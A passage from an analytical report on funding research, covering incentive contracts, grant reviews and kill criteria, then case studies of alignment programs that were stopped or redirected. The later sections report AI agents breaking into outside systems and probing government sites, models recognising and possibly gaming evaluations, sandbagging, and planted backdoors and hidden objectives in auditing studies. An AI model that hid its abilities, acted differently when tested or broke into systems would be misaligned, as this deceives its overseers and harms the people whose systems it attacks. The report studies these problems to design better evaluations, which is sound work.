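Which method is better depends on how long the work lasts. Over one year, the known method wins by 0.5 to 0.4. Over five years, trying the new method first wins by 2.88 to 2.5, because the researcher has four more years to use what they learned in the first.

The contract matters too. The next table shows the researcher's expected earnings over two years if each success that counts pays 1.

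| Contract | Known method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every success, job safe after an early failure | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Pay for every success, dismissal after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Pay for second-year success only, job safe | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Pay for second-year success only, dismissal after an early failure | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the threat of dismissal makes the known method the better choice. In the last row, exploring is still better, but only because the known method also fails in half of all first years. If the known method always got the researcher through the first review, it would earn 0.50 and exploring would earn 0.32. An early review therefore does the most harm when the researcher has a safe way to pass it.

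Manso's researcher can also do nothing, and the funder can't see what the researcher chose. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for an early success by itself. It pays for two successes in a row, which are more likely with the new method (32%) than with the known one (25%), and for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is less likely to work, an early failure can be the stronger sign that the researcher tried it, and the cheapest contract may then pay for the failure.

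Reviews can still be useful, because the researcher in the model needs prompt feedback to know when a method has failed and drop it. The threat of dismissal also discourages idleness, so it can either increase or reduce exploration overall.

It is harder to convince researchers that the funder will tolerate failure. After a failure, the funder may prefer to let the researcher go, and a researcher who expects this will avoid risk. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge to aim for a 30% failure rate. Only 10% of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that too many failures would make the rest of the bank reject the team, and senior managers considered raising the target to 40%.

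### A lemonade stand with five contracts

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions on people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe and a price for the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best plan was to move to the school and sell a very different drink. Moving without changing the recipe or price earned less than staying, so participants usually had to accept some bad rounds to find the best plan.

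Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the participants to different contracts.

| Contract | Participants | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are too low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

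The threat of an early end removed nearly all the benefit of paying for late profits. A payment worth $2.50 to anyone whose game ended early restored more than half of that benefit. Participants on a fixed wage could also explore without losing money, but they explored less systematically. 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who earned half of the late profits.

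This is the cleanest evidence on the subject because participants were randomly assigned, but it comes from a game that took about an hour. Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring would be profitable. They also set a profit threshold that participants could reach without exploring, and they say that the predicted harm depends on that choice. The experiment shows that people respond to the threat of early termination roughly as the model predicts, but it doesn't show how often real research resembles the game.

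### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. They awarded the grant and advised him to drop that project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. He believed he would have lost his funding if the evidence had come too late. His case doesn't show how many other scientists dropped projects because reviewers advised them to.

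*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. The prize winners depended more on NIH grants. The institute usually appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, and gives them detailed feedback. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project, and its renewal depends heavily on results.

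Even these prize winners were not a fair comparison at first, because the Howard Hughes scientists already averaged 8.5 papers among the most cited 1% in their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from their record as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, career age, sex, degree and type of research. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the Howard Hughes scientists and left out 49 people who had no good counterpart. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

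In the preferred estimates, an appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers in the most cited 5% by 55%, and of papers in the most cited 1% by 97%. The last figure is imprecise, since its published standard error implies a 95% range from about 23% to 215%.

The Howard Hughes scientists also published about a third more flops, meaning papers with a lower citation ranking than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso take this as a sign of riskier work, but the scientists were publishing more papers of every kind. With the same weighting method for both measures, the number of papers rises by about 25% and the number of flops by 31% to 37%, so each paper was only slightly more likely to flop. The papers' subjects are better evidence of exploration, because they were newer and overlapped less with the scientists' earlier work.

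For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published highly cited papers at about the same rate, and the benefit appeared only after four or five years. A funder who compared them after three years would have seen no effect.

Selection could still explain part of the difference. The institute's judges may have recognised people who were about to do something new, and adjusting for past papers and grants can't correct for that. The institute also gave its scientists generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. Their laboratories may also have attracted better students. Longer terms and lenient reviews probably helped, since the before-and-after comparison removes fixed differences in talent. But the study can't separate the effect of terms and reviews from the effects of money, freedom and feedback.

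Howard Hughes ended the appointments of about 15% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, so roughly four in ten had gone after two terms. The number of papers a scientist had published made little difference to the first decision but clearly affected the second. Each extra paper in the most cited 1% raised the chance of a second renewal by about five percentage points.

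### Patient investors

Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, rated venture firms by their willingness to keep investing in companies that were doing badly. Among companies that later went public, those with more tolerant investors were more innovative, especially if they had faced a high risk of failure. They report that this was not simply because tolerant investors had matched with more promising companies.

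Their sample leaves out all companies that never went public, including those that a patient investor supported for years without success. It can therefore show a benefit of patience but not its cost. Guler treated much the same behavior as a mistake in the study of venture investors discussed earlier. Both findings could be right if patience helps the companies that survive but lowers the investor's average return.

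Tian and Wang also found that a shortage of capital and worries about their own careers made investors less tolerant of failure, particularly at less experienced investment firms. Investors who stop funding a company early may therefore be responding to their own situation rather than the company's results.

### What a promise not to stop costs

In contrast, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a funder who promises not to stop projects has to be more selective at the start, and so begins fewer radical ones than a funder who can stop them cheaply.

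The effect can be large. In the earlier venture example, a $4 million test determined whether a company got another $10 million and a 40% chance of selling for $100 million. To break even, an investor who could leave after a failed test needed the company to have at least a 13.3% chance of passing, while one who had promised both payments needed at least 35%.

Suppose each company has a 20% chance of passing the review and two investors have $140 million each. The investor who can stop after the first payment pays an average of $6 million per company, so they can back about 23 companies and expect 1.9 successes. The investor who has promised both payments can back only ten and expect 0.8. They would match the first investor only if the promise made founders so much bolder or more productive that each company's chance of success rose from 8% to nearly 19%.

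Howard Hughes seems to fit this argument, since it offers generous terms only to scientists with exceptional records. But a funder can commit to a researcher without committing to a particular project. In Manso's model, a researcher whose new method fails goes back to the known one. The funder keeps paying the researcher but spends nothing more on the failed idea, and the second year is still worth 0.5 successes. In the venture example, by contrast, the expensive part of the promise is the $10 million for a company that has already failed its test.

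A funder with other useful work to offer can therefore be strict with projects and tolerant of people, with little loss. This is harder for a venture investor, because a company with one product usually has nothing else for its staff to do.

### The program manager's freedom

DARPA and ARPA-E also want breakthroughs, but their quarterly reports and go/no-go milestones look like the opposite of what Manso recommends. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues reply that the program manager, not the team, does most of the exploring.

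Manso's model suggests another reason this could work. The funder has to tolerate failure in the model because it can't see which method the researcher uses. The more the funder can see, the more it can pay for the attempt instead of the result. A program manager who knows the field and talks to a team every quarter can check that the team is trying the risky approach in its contract.

This protects only the exploration that the manager has already thought of. If a team has a better idea halfway through, the manager has to change the milestones, or the team may stop learning, as Sethi and Iqbal found with strict gates in companies. ARPA-E's managers changed milestones often and terminated few projects, so its teams may have faced less of a threat than the formal rules suggest.

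Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues also suggest that these agencies' practices work best together. For example, a manager's freedom to choose controversial projects is more useful if the manager can also stop them. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet studied these interactions. If they are right, an agency that copied the quarterly milestones but let a cautious committee choose the projects would make its teams avoid risks and get little exploration in return.

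### Timing, questions and consequences

Critics of short grants often combine three complaints: that the review comes too soon, that reviewers ask for the wrong thing, and that the people involved lose too much if the reviewers say no. A funder can address each of these separately.

| Funder | Time before the first review | What reviewers look for | If funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes | Usually five years | At first, new projects with uncertain results | Two more years of reduced support |
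| NIH, standard grant | Three to five years | Results so far and preliminary evidence for the next project | The money stops |
| ARPA-E | Three months | Progress towards agreed technical milestones | The team loses the rest of its award |

The usual Howard Hughes term is at most about two years longer than a standard NIH grant, which seems too small a difference to explain twice as many top papers. The institute's first review also paid little attention to publications, so most scientists had about ten years before their record counted heavily. None of these studies isolated the effect of the time before the first review. The institute appointed some scientists for three or seven years, but the term length depended on academic rank, so comparing them would mostly compare junior scientists with senior ones.

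An early review should do little harm if a team can pass it by running a risky test and reporting a clear failure. Reviews become harmful when reviewers ask for results that the known method can supply, as with the profit threshold in the lemonade game. Manso's argument for prompt feedback also supports early reviews, if they help the team decide what to try next.

Only the consequences for people have been tested separately in an experiment. Ederer and Manso kept the review date and profit threshold the same but added a small payment for those who failed. The share of participants who found the best location rose from 45% to 65%. The extra two years at Howard Hughes offer similar protection by giving a scientist time to find another funder before closing the laboratory.

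## How have alignment programs been stopped or redirected?

Four alignment programs have a fairly clear public record of how they stopped or changed direction. None had published a kill criterion, and only one changed direction because of a direct test of its method.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. The program aimed to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. If the system designed a controller for an electricity grid, for example, a *gatekeeper* would check the design against a mathematical model of the grid and a written safety rule, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. It would approve the design only with a proof that the controller kept within the limit. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reports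 that ARIA wanted a scalable demonstration in one field by the end of the program.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas.

| Area | What it would produce | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and software for writing models and safety rules and for checking proofs | Continued, with more money |
| Machine learning | AI that helps write the models, reasons from them, finds proofs and trains controllers | Cancelled in late 2025 |
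| Applications | Trials in fields such as energy and medical supply chains | Second phase dropped, then refocused on cybersecurity |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals from April of that year, sets out two planned phases for the machine-learning area. In the first, up to five teams would share about £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In the second, ARIA would give one non-profit organisation £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027. Like a venture investor's first round, the first phase would give ARIA information before it committed much more money. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody in the second phase.

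### A selection that nobody expected to produce a winner

Applications for the £18 million were due on 1 October 2025. As that date approached, the program director, David Dalrymple, thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. He recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it hadn't occurred to him to abandon the process so late. He mentioned his doubts to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

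His reason was that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the program. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less. He relied on a trend across four or five leading models, including measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

ARIA had not yet chosen a performer, so none had missed a milestone. In the second call, *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), ARIA asked applicants to propose technical milestones, which it would settle with the winner at the start of the project. The call also gave delivery dates for the other two areas. The table compares some of these dates with what happened after the change of plan.

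| Date in the call | Planned milestone | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning team approves the tooling teams' requirements | There was no machine-learning team |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas | ARIA had already dropped the next phase |
| August–September 2027 | The machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance of the tools | ARIA is still working out who will maintain them |
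| End of 2027 | Applications teams deliver products or real pilots | The program still ends then, with cybersecurity as its first application |

These milestones could have shown that work was late or incomplete, but not that it was no longer needed, which was the reason ARIA gave for stopping. Foghorn's team also had to consider whether its work was still needed when gasoline became cheaper, but it had a price threshold to compare with the market.

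ARIA had anticipated the problem, though. In both calls, it asked applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf AI already did on each of the four machine-learning objectives, and to forecast their own results while allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA could have turned these requests into a criterion, such as cancelling the award if off-the-shelf models reached a certain score on the objectives before the contract began.

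Such a test would also have been more direct evidence than the METR trend Dalrymple cites, which mainly concerns software tasks. The cancelled area included modelling physical systems and training controllers with safety guarantees. An AI that writes excellent code may still be bad at judging whether its model of a power grid leaves out something important. The trend made the decision reasonable, but it was indirect evidence of the abilities the program needed.

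Later progress partly supports the forecast. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new program thesis that ARIA published in May 2026, cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program without help. The testers estimated that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. This is impressive evidence about coding, but rebuilding a program is different from proving it correct.

The late stop probably saved applicants little work. Their proposals were to be 30–50 pages long and include evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, and many teams must have done much of this already. ARIA avoided several weeks of reviews and interviews. More importantly, it removed the risk that reviewers would feel obliged to choose a team after spending those weeks comparing five or ten good ones.

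### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area, according to Nora Ammann, who worked on the program from the beginning and had succeeded Dalrymple as director by April 2026. Work there continued under the existing contracts, and ARIA's June 2026 project list, *Safeguarded AI*, still includes 22 theory projects.

In early 2026 the agency also dropped the second phase of the applications area. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. One of these projects, whose team had interviewed more than 80 people working in medical supply chains, was still developing its tools with industrial partners later in the year.

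This second change had deeper causes. The program had aimed to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's main page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program therefore switched to using AI to prove that important software is secure, which could make society more resilient even if nobody adopts gatekeepers.

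This fits the pattern Adner and Levinthal described. The program's main argument had weakened, but ARIA found a new use for its tools and kept its £59 million in place. There are good reasons to think this was more than an unwillingness to stop. ARIA published the assumption that had failed, cancelled a large award, and wrote a new thesis that people can judge separately. The new goal also had some evidence behind it, because DARPA had shown a decade earlier that software with mathematical proofs could resist determined attackers. However, success at securing software would not show that the original plan could have controlled a dangerous AI.

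HASH, a software company with funding from the program, is continuing the cancelled research by investing in AI that builds models of the world. Its founder, Vilkinsons, says in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the question still matters, although the program has stepped back from it. HASH sells related products, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view.

Work in the new direction has moved quickly since mid-2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a call that closed on 1 July offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure software and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack that software. By autumn, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones.

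In September ARIA opened a further call, described on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system the teams verify. This gives ARIA frequent evidence from people who did not build the software. ARIA doesn't specify on the page what result would end a project, and it again reserves the right to make no awards.

ARIA (2026) argues that fixed terms force its program directors to cut projects that aren't working. In this case, a colleague's question seems to have mattered more than the fixed term. Dalrymple already doubted that the selection would produce a winner and had the ARPA-style discretion to stop it, but he was still running it when the colleague asked.

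### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In March 2025 it gave lower priority to one of the field's most popular methods after testing it on a practical task.

When a language model reads text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, x. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild this list from a few items in a large dictionary:

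x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping nearly all f values at zero. Researchers hope each pattern will then match an idea people can recognise, such as a request for something dangerous.

The DeepMind team tested whether these patterns helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. They compared the patterns with a *linear probe*, an old, simple method that takes little compute. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results, using weights learned from labelled examples. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

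| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt |
| One autoencoder pattern | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 patterns together | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on new kinds |
| Autoencoder trained further on chat data | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe also did worse on new kinds of prompt when the team gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of x instead of x. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the task required, so choosing patterns better would not have solved the whole problem.

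This was a good test because it compared autoencoders with a simple alternative on an outcome people might care about. Earlier work had often judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed their input or how sensible their patterns looked, and a method can do well on both without being useful. But the test covered only one task, which suited probes because the team already knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples.

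Other studies have found similar results for tasks of this kind. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. Some researchers worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. DeepMind has since applied what it learned about probes to detecting misuse of Gemini, its main AI product (Kramár and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*).

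Autoencoders may still be better at finding things nobody thought to look for, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues. A probe can't help with dangers that have no labelled examples, and those may matter more for alignment. The DeepMind team did not abandon autoencoders, and in December 2025 it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a large collection of them and related tools for other researchers. If the team had treated its result as proof that the method was useless, it might have made a false kill.

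### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever (2023), set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

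The announcement set a deadline and a demanding test of success, which was to convince other experts that the problem was solved, but it included no intermediate milestone to show by, say, 2025 whether the team was on course.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four-year effort, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was spreading the group's work more widely across its research.

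None of these accounts cites a failed experiment. The team had published mixed but encouraging results from a study of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival company, to work on much the same problems. The team's end is therefore evidence about its support within OpenAI, but provides very little evidence about whether its research would have worked.

A go/no-go milestone on the research would not have prevented this. A funder that promises a resource can also set a date to check that it arrived, which would have revealed the missing 20% much earlier.

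### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit, began studying the dangers of advanced AI long before most universities did. In 2017 it started several new lines of technical research. Soares (2018), then its executive director, wrote in *2018 Update* that these included a search for new foundations for AI whose reasoning would be easier to understand. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly because it feared they might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

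Three years later MIRI said this research had largely failed. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) explains that progress had been slow and that neither Soares nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make the research the main effort. They had set no public deadline. This resembles the earlier model in which a team gradually loses confidence while waiting for a breakthrough, although MIRI published no probabilities.

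Leaders rarely openly describe their own favoured research as a failure, which makes the judgment more believable. But because much of the work was private, outsiders could not check whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time.

In January 2024 MIRI made a larger change, putting policy and public communication ahead of alignment research because its leaders had concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year, several researchers left to continue MIRI's older mathematical work independently. Like ARIA, MIRI changed course partly because AI was advancing too fast for its original plan, though ARIA expected those advances to do some of its work.

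### Comparing the four

| Program | Criterion beforehand | Evidence that decided | Who decided | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | No kill criterion, but ARIA could select nobody | Faster AI progress, and less hope that others would adopt gatekeepers | Program director and ARIA's leaders | Tooling, current projects and the full budget |
| Sparse autoencoders | No published threshold | Worse results than a linear probe | The research team | Autoencoders as one tool among several |
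| Superalignment | A four-year goal with no published interim test | No research result; both leaders had resigned | OpenAI's leaders | Some staff and research, in other teams |
| MIRI's 2017 research | None published | Slow progress and the leaders' loss of confidence | MIRI's leaders | Other mathematical research, until 2024 |

In three of the four cases, people who had championed the work helped to end it. The experiments on escalation suggest that this should be hard. The cases don't contradict them, because leaders rarely announce that they have lost faith in a program that is still running, and a list of published decisions therefore leaves such programs out.

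AI companies paused training in 2026 because their systems were unsafe to run, not because a line of research had failed, and they intended to resume. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). After further incidents in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*).

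## What works for alignment programs whose results are hard to measure?

A funder has to find a test it can trust before writing a kill criterion for an alignment program. The methods in earlier sections all depend on conditions that alignment programs only partly meet.

| What a gate needs | Where it matters most | Do alignment programs have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A test that predicts the outcome | Early drug trials | Partly. Researchers can test methods on current models, but nobody knows how well the results predict what later models will do |
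| Steady data | Futility rules in clinical trials | Some do. Experiments on models can give results within days, but theoretical work may give none for years |
| A decision-maker independent of the team | Data monitoring committees | Sometimes, but a program's own champions often help to decide |
| A payoff with a limit | Deciding whether a failed test should end a project | No. Some people think that success could prevent a global catastrophe |
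| A better use for the money | Venture rounds and DARPA's competing teams | Usually, because the same researchers could try another approach |

Because the payoff has no agreed limit, a funder may have good reason to continue even after a failed test, as in the earlier worked example.

A purely theoretical program may have nothing to test, in which case its funder can do little better than set a deadline, as in the earlier model of research that produces no news until a breakthrough. Programs that experiment on AI models have more options.

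### Why a good early result may not last

Methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started the TrojAI program to find *trojans*, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of methods that looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. These methods were fast, but they were much less effective on large models than on small ones.

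Some alignment results from small models carry over to larger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents looked for ways to train ten known failures, such as deception, out of small models. The best remedies also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so this is limited evidence about the most advanced systems.

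A second obstacle is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported in September 2025. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and ordinary use and asked which was which. Given one example of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each company's range, the newest model did best. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they always think about it.

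Models also sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models chances to sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

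More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize. Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) copied the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, even the best model could then pick out the simulation only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to the models than real use did. Some of this may be unavoidable, because dramatic situations are rare in practice and so are good reason to suspect a test.

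According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A funder might conclude that a program has made models behave better when it has only made them better at spotting tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. A sensible precaution is to measure how well models recognise tests before and after the program, and to treat a good score as inconclusive if recognition has risen. In some experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any remedy that made models more aware of being tested.

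The third obstacle is that AI can change faster than a program does. IARPA announced TrojAI in early 2019, when the flaws it worried about were mostly in systems such as image classifiers. Its teams could begin work on large language models only after Meta released one openly in February 2023. By the end of the program, Reese and colleagues considered traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. ARIA faced a different version of this problem because it expected AI progress to supply much of what it was about to fund. At each review, a funder should therefore ask whether it would start the same program today, even if the team has met every milestone.

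### Tests that a method can fail

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask a team that hasn't been told what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can mark the team's answer right or wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

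Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by adding models without the flaw. One team trained five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. The other three had harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make an investigator suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly and had mislabeled all three harmless models as sandbagging. They classified two correctly after another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models.

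Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to judge a method. Someone tossing a coin would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at least four right just as often. The first result therefore doesn't show that the investigators did worse than guessing, and a good score would have been almost as hard to interpret.

A new method also needs to be compared with a simple one on the same practical task. Google DeepMind made such a comparison between sparse autoencoders and linear probes. Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader one using 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

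| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, and a tool that makes the model answer more honestly | 22.3% |
| Ordinary conversation, and a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The honesty tool, which alters the model's internal activity, misled investigators because it often produced false confessions of faults. Other tools that read or alter a model's internals helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting tools. A 40% success rate reported by an interpretability team might seem impressive to readers who didn't have the 58% rate for comparison.

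Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often overlooked or misread good evidence from their tools. A review should therefore measure whether people or agents reach the right answer with a tool, not whether its output looks informative to someone who already knows the answer.

Finally, outsiders can repeat the work. Needham and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how well models recognise that they are being tested, using a fixed set of questions chosen for their performance on one model. Li and colleagues rechecked the method and found that questions that suit one model can give results little better than guessing on another. The results also depended on which model had written the conversations, which could change how the models ranked. Newer models still recognised tests well above chance, so the main finding held. A funder can pay another team to run a similar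 check before the review, using the method's code and instructions.

### A gate for a two-year interpretability program

Suppose a funder is considering a program to detect hidden harmful behaviour from a model's internal activity. The first year would cost $1 million and the second $2 million. (The program and its costs are invented.) The team could answer the Heilmeier questions like this:

| Question | Answer |
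|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Tell whether a model has a harmful habit that it hides in conversation |
| How is it done today? | Investigators question the model, but they miss many planted flaws |
| What is new? | Our tool reads activity inside the model, which may be harder to disguise than its answers |
| Who cares? | Developers who have to decide whether a model is safe to release |
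| What are the risks? | The tool may find only planted flaws, or do no better than questioning |
| How much will it cost? | $3 million |
| How long will it take? | Two years |
| What are the exams? | Sort 20 unfamiliar models at month 12, and 20 larger ones at month 24 |

For the first exam, an outside group trains 20 models, plants a flaw in half of them and gives the others harmless quirks. The team doesn't know how many are flawed, and has a fixed time to label each one "flawed" or "clean". The pass mark is 15 correct labels. The funder writes down the rules at the start, and somebody outside the team holds the answers and makes the decision.

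A team that guesses has a 2% chance of passing. A tool that is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance, so the exam would kill one good tool in five. A retest can prevent most of these false kills. In the last column below, a team that scores 13 or 14 gets one more exam with 20 new models.

| How often the tool is right | Passes the first exam | Passes with a retest for near misses |
|---|---|---|
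| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 13% | 16% |
| 70% | 42% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99% |

Retesting every team that fails would pass slightly more of the good tools, 96%. But it would double the share of guessers that pass, to 4%, and nearly all guessers would need a second exam. A single exam with 40 models and a pass mark of 27 would pass 98% of the good tools and 2% of the guessers, but every team would have to examine twice as many models.

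At the pace of the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' exercise, even 20 would take 640 person-hours, or about a month for four people.

A second team should take the same exam using only ordinary prompts. If both teams get 16 right, the new tool has passed but has not improved on prompting. Even if the tool is right 80% of the time and prompting 65%, the tool would still tie or lose in roughly one exam in five, so a narrow loss is a reason to run more comparisons before ending the program.

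### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

False beliefs and odd habits that researchers deliberately train into models may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models given such beliefs or habits by training on narrow material. The training left traces in the models' activity even when they processed unrelated text. An AI investigator with access to these traces was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than investigators limited to prompting.

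A tool could therefore pass the exam by detecting that somebody had tampered with a model, without identifying what was wrong. Training the clean models in a similar way, but to have harmless quirks, makes this much harder. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

Taylor and colleagues point out that their models came from people trying to fool investigators, so planted flaws may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The difficulty also depends on how researchers plant and conceal the flaw. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, investigators succeeded on average in 51% of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22% with the hardest. An exam that uses only one kind could make a tool look much better or worse than it is.

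Even a "clean" model can have flaws nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers found that models can learn false shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers might exploit these much like planted trojans. When a team reports a flaw in a clean model, the organisers should check it before marking it wrong, because the flaw may be real. They could also include a few models with flaws that developers originally found by accident.

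Even so, a pass is not strong evidence that the tool would catch a natural flaw in a more advanced model, so it should be used only to release the second year's money. If a developer treats a pass as proof that a model is safe to release, a false pass could do far more harm than wasting $2 million.

### Patience or stopping?

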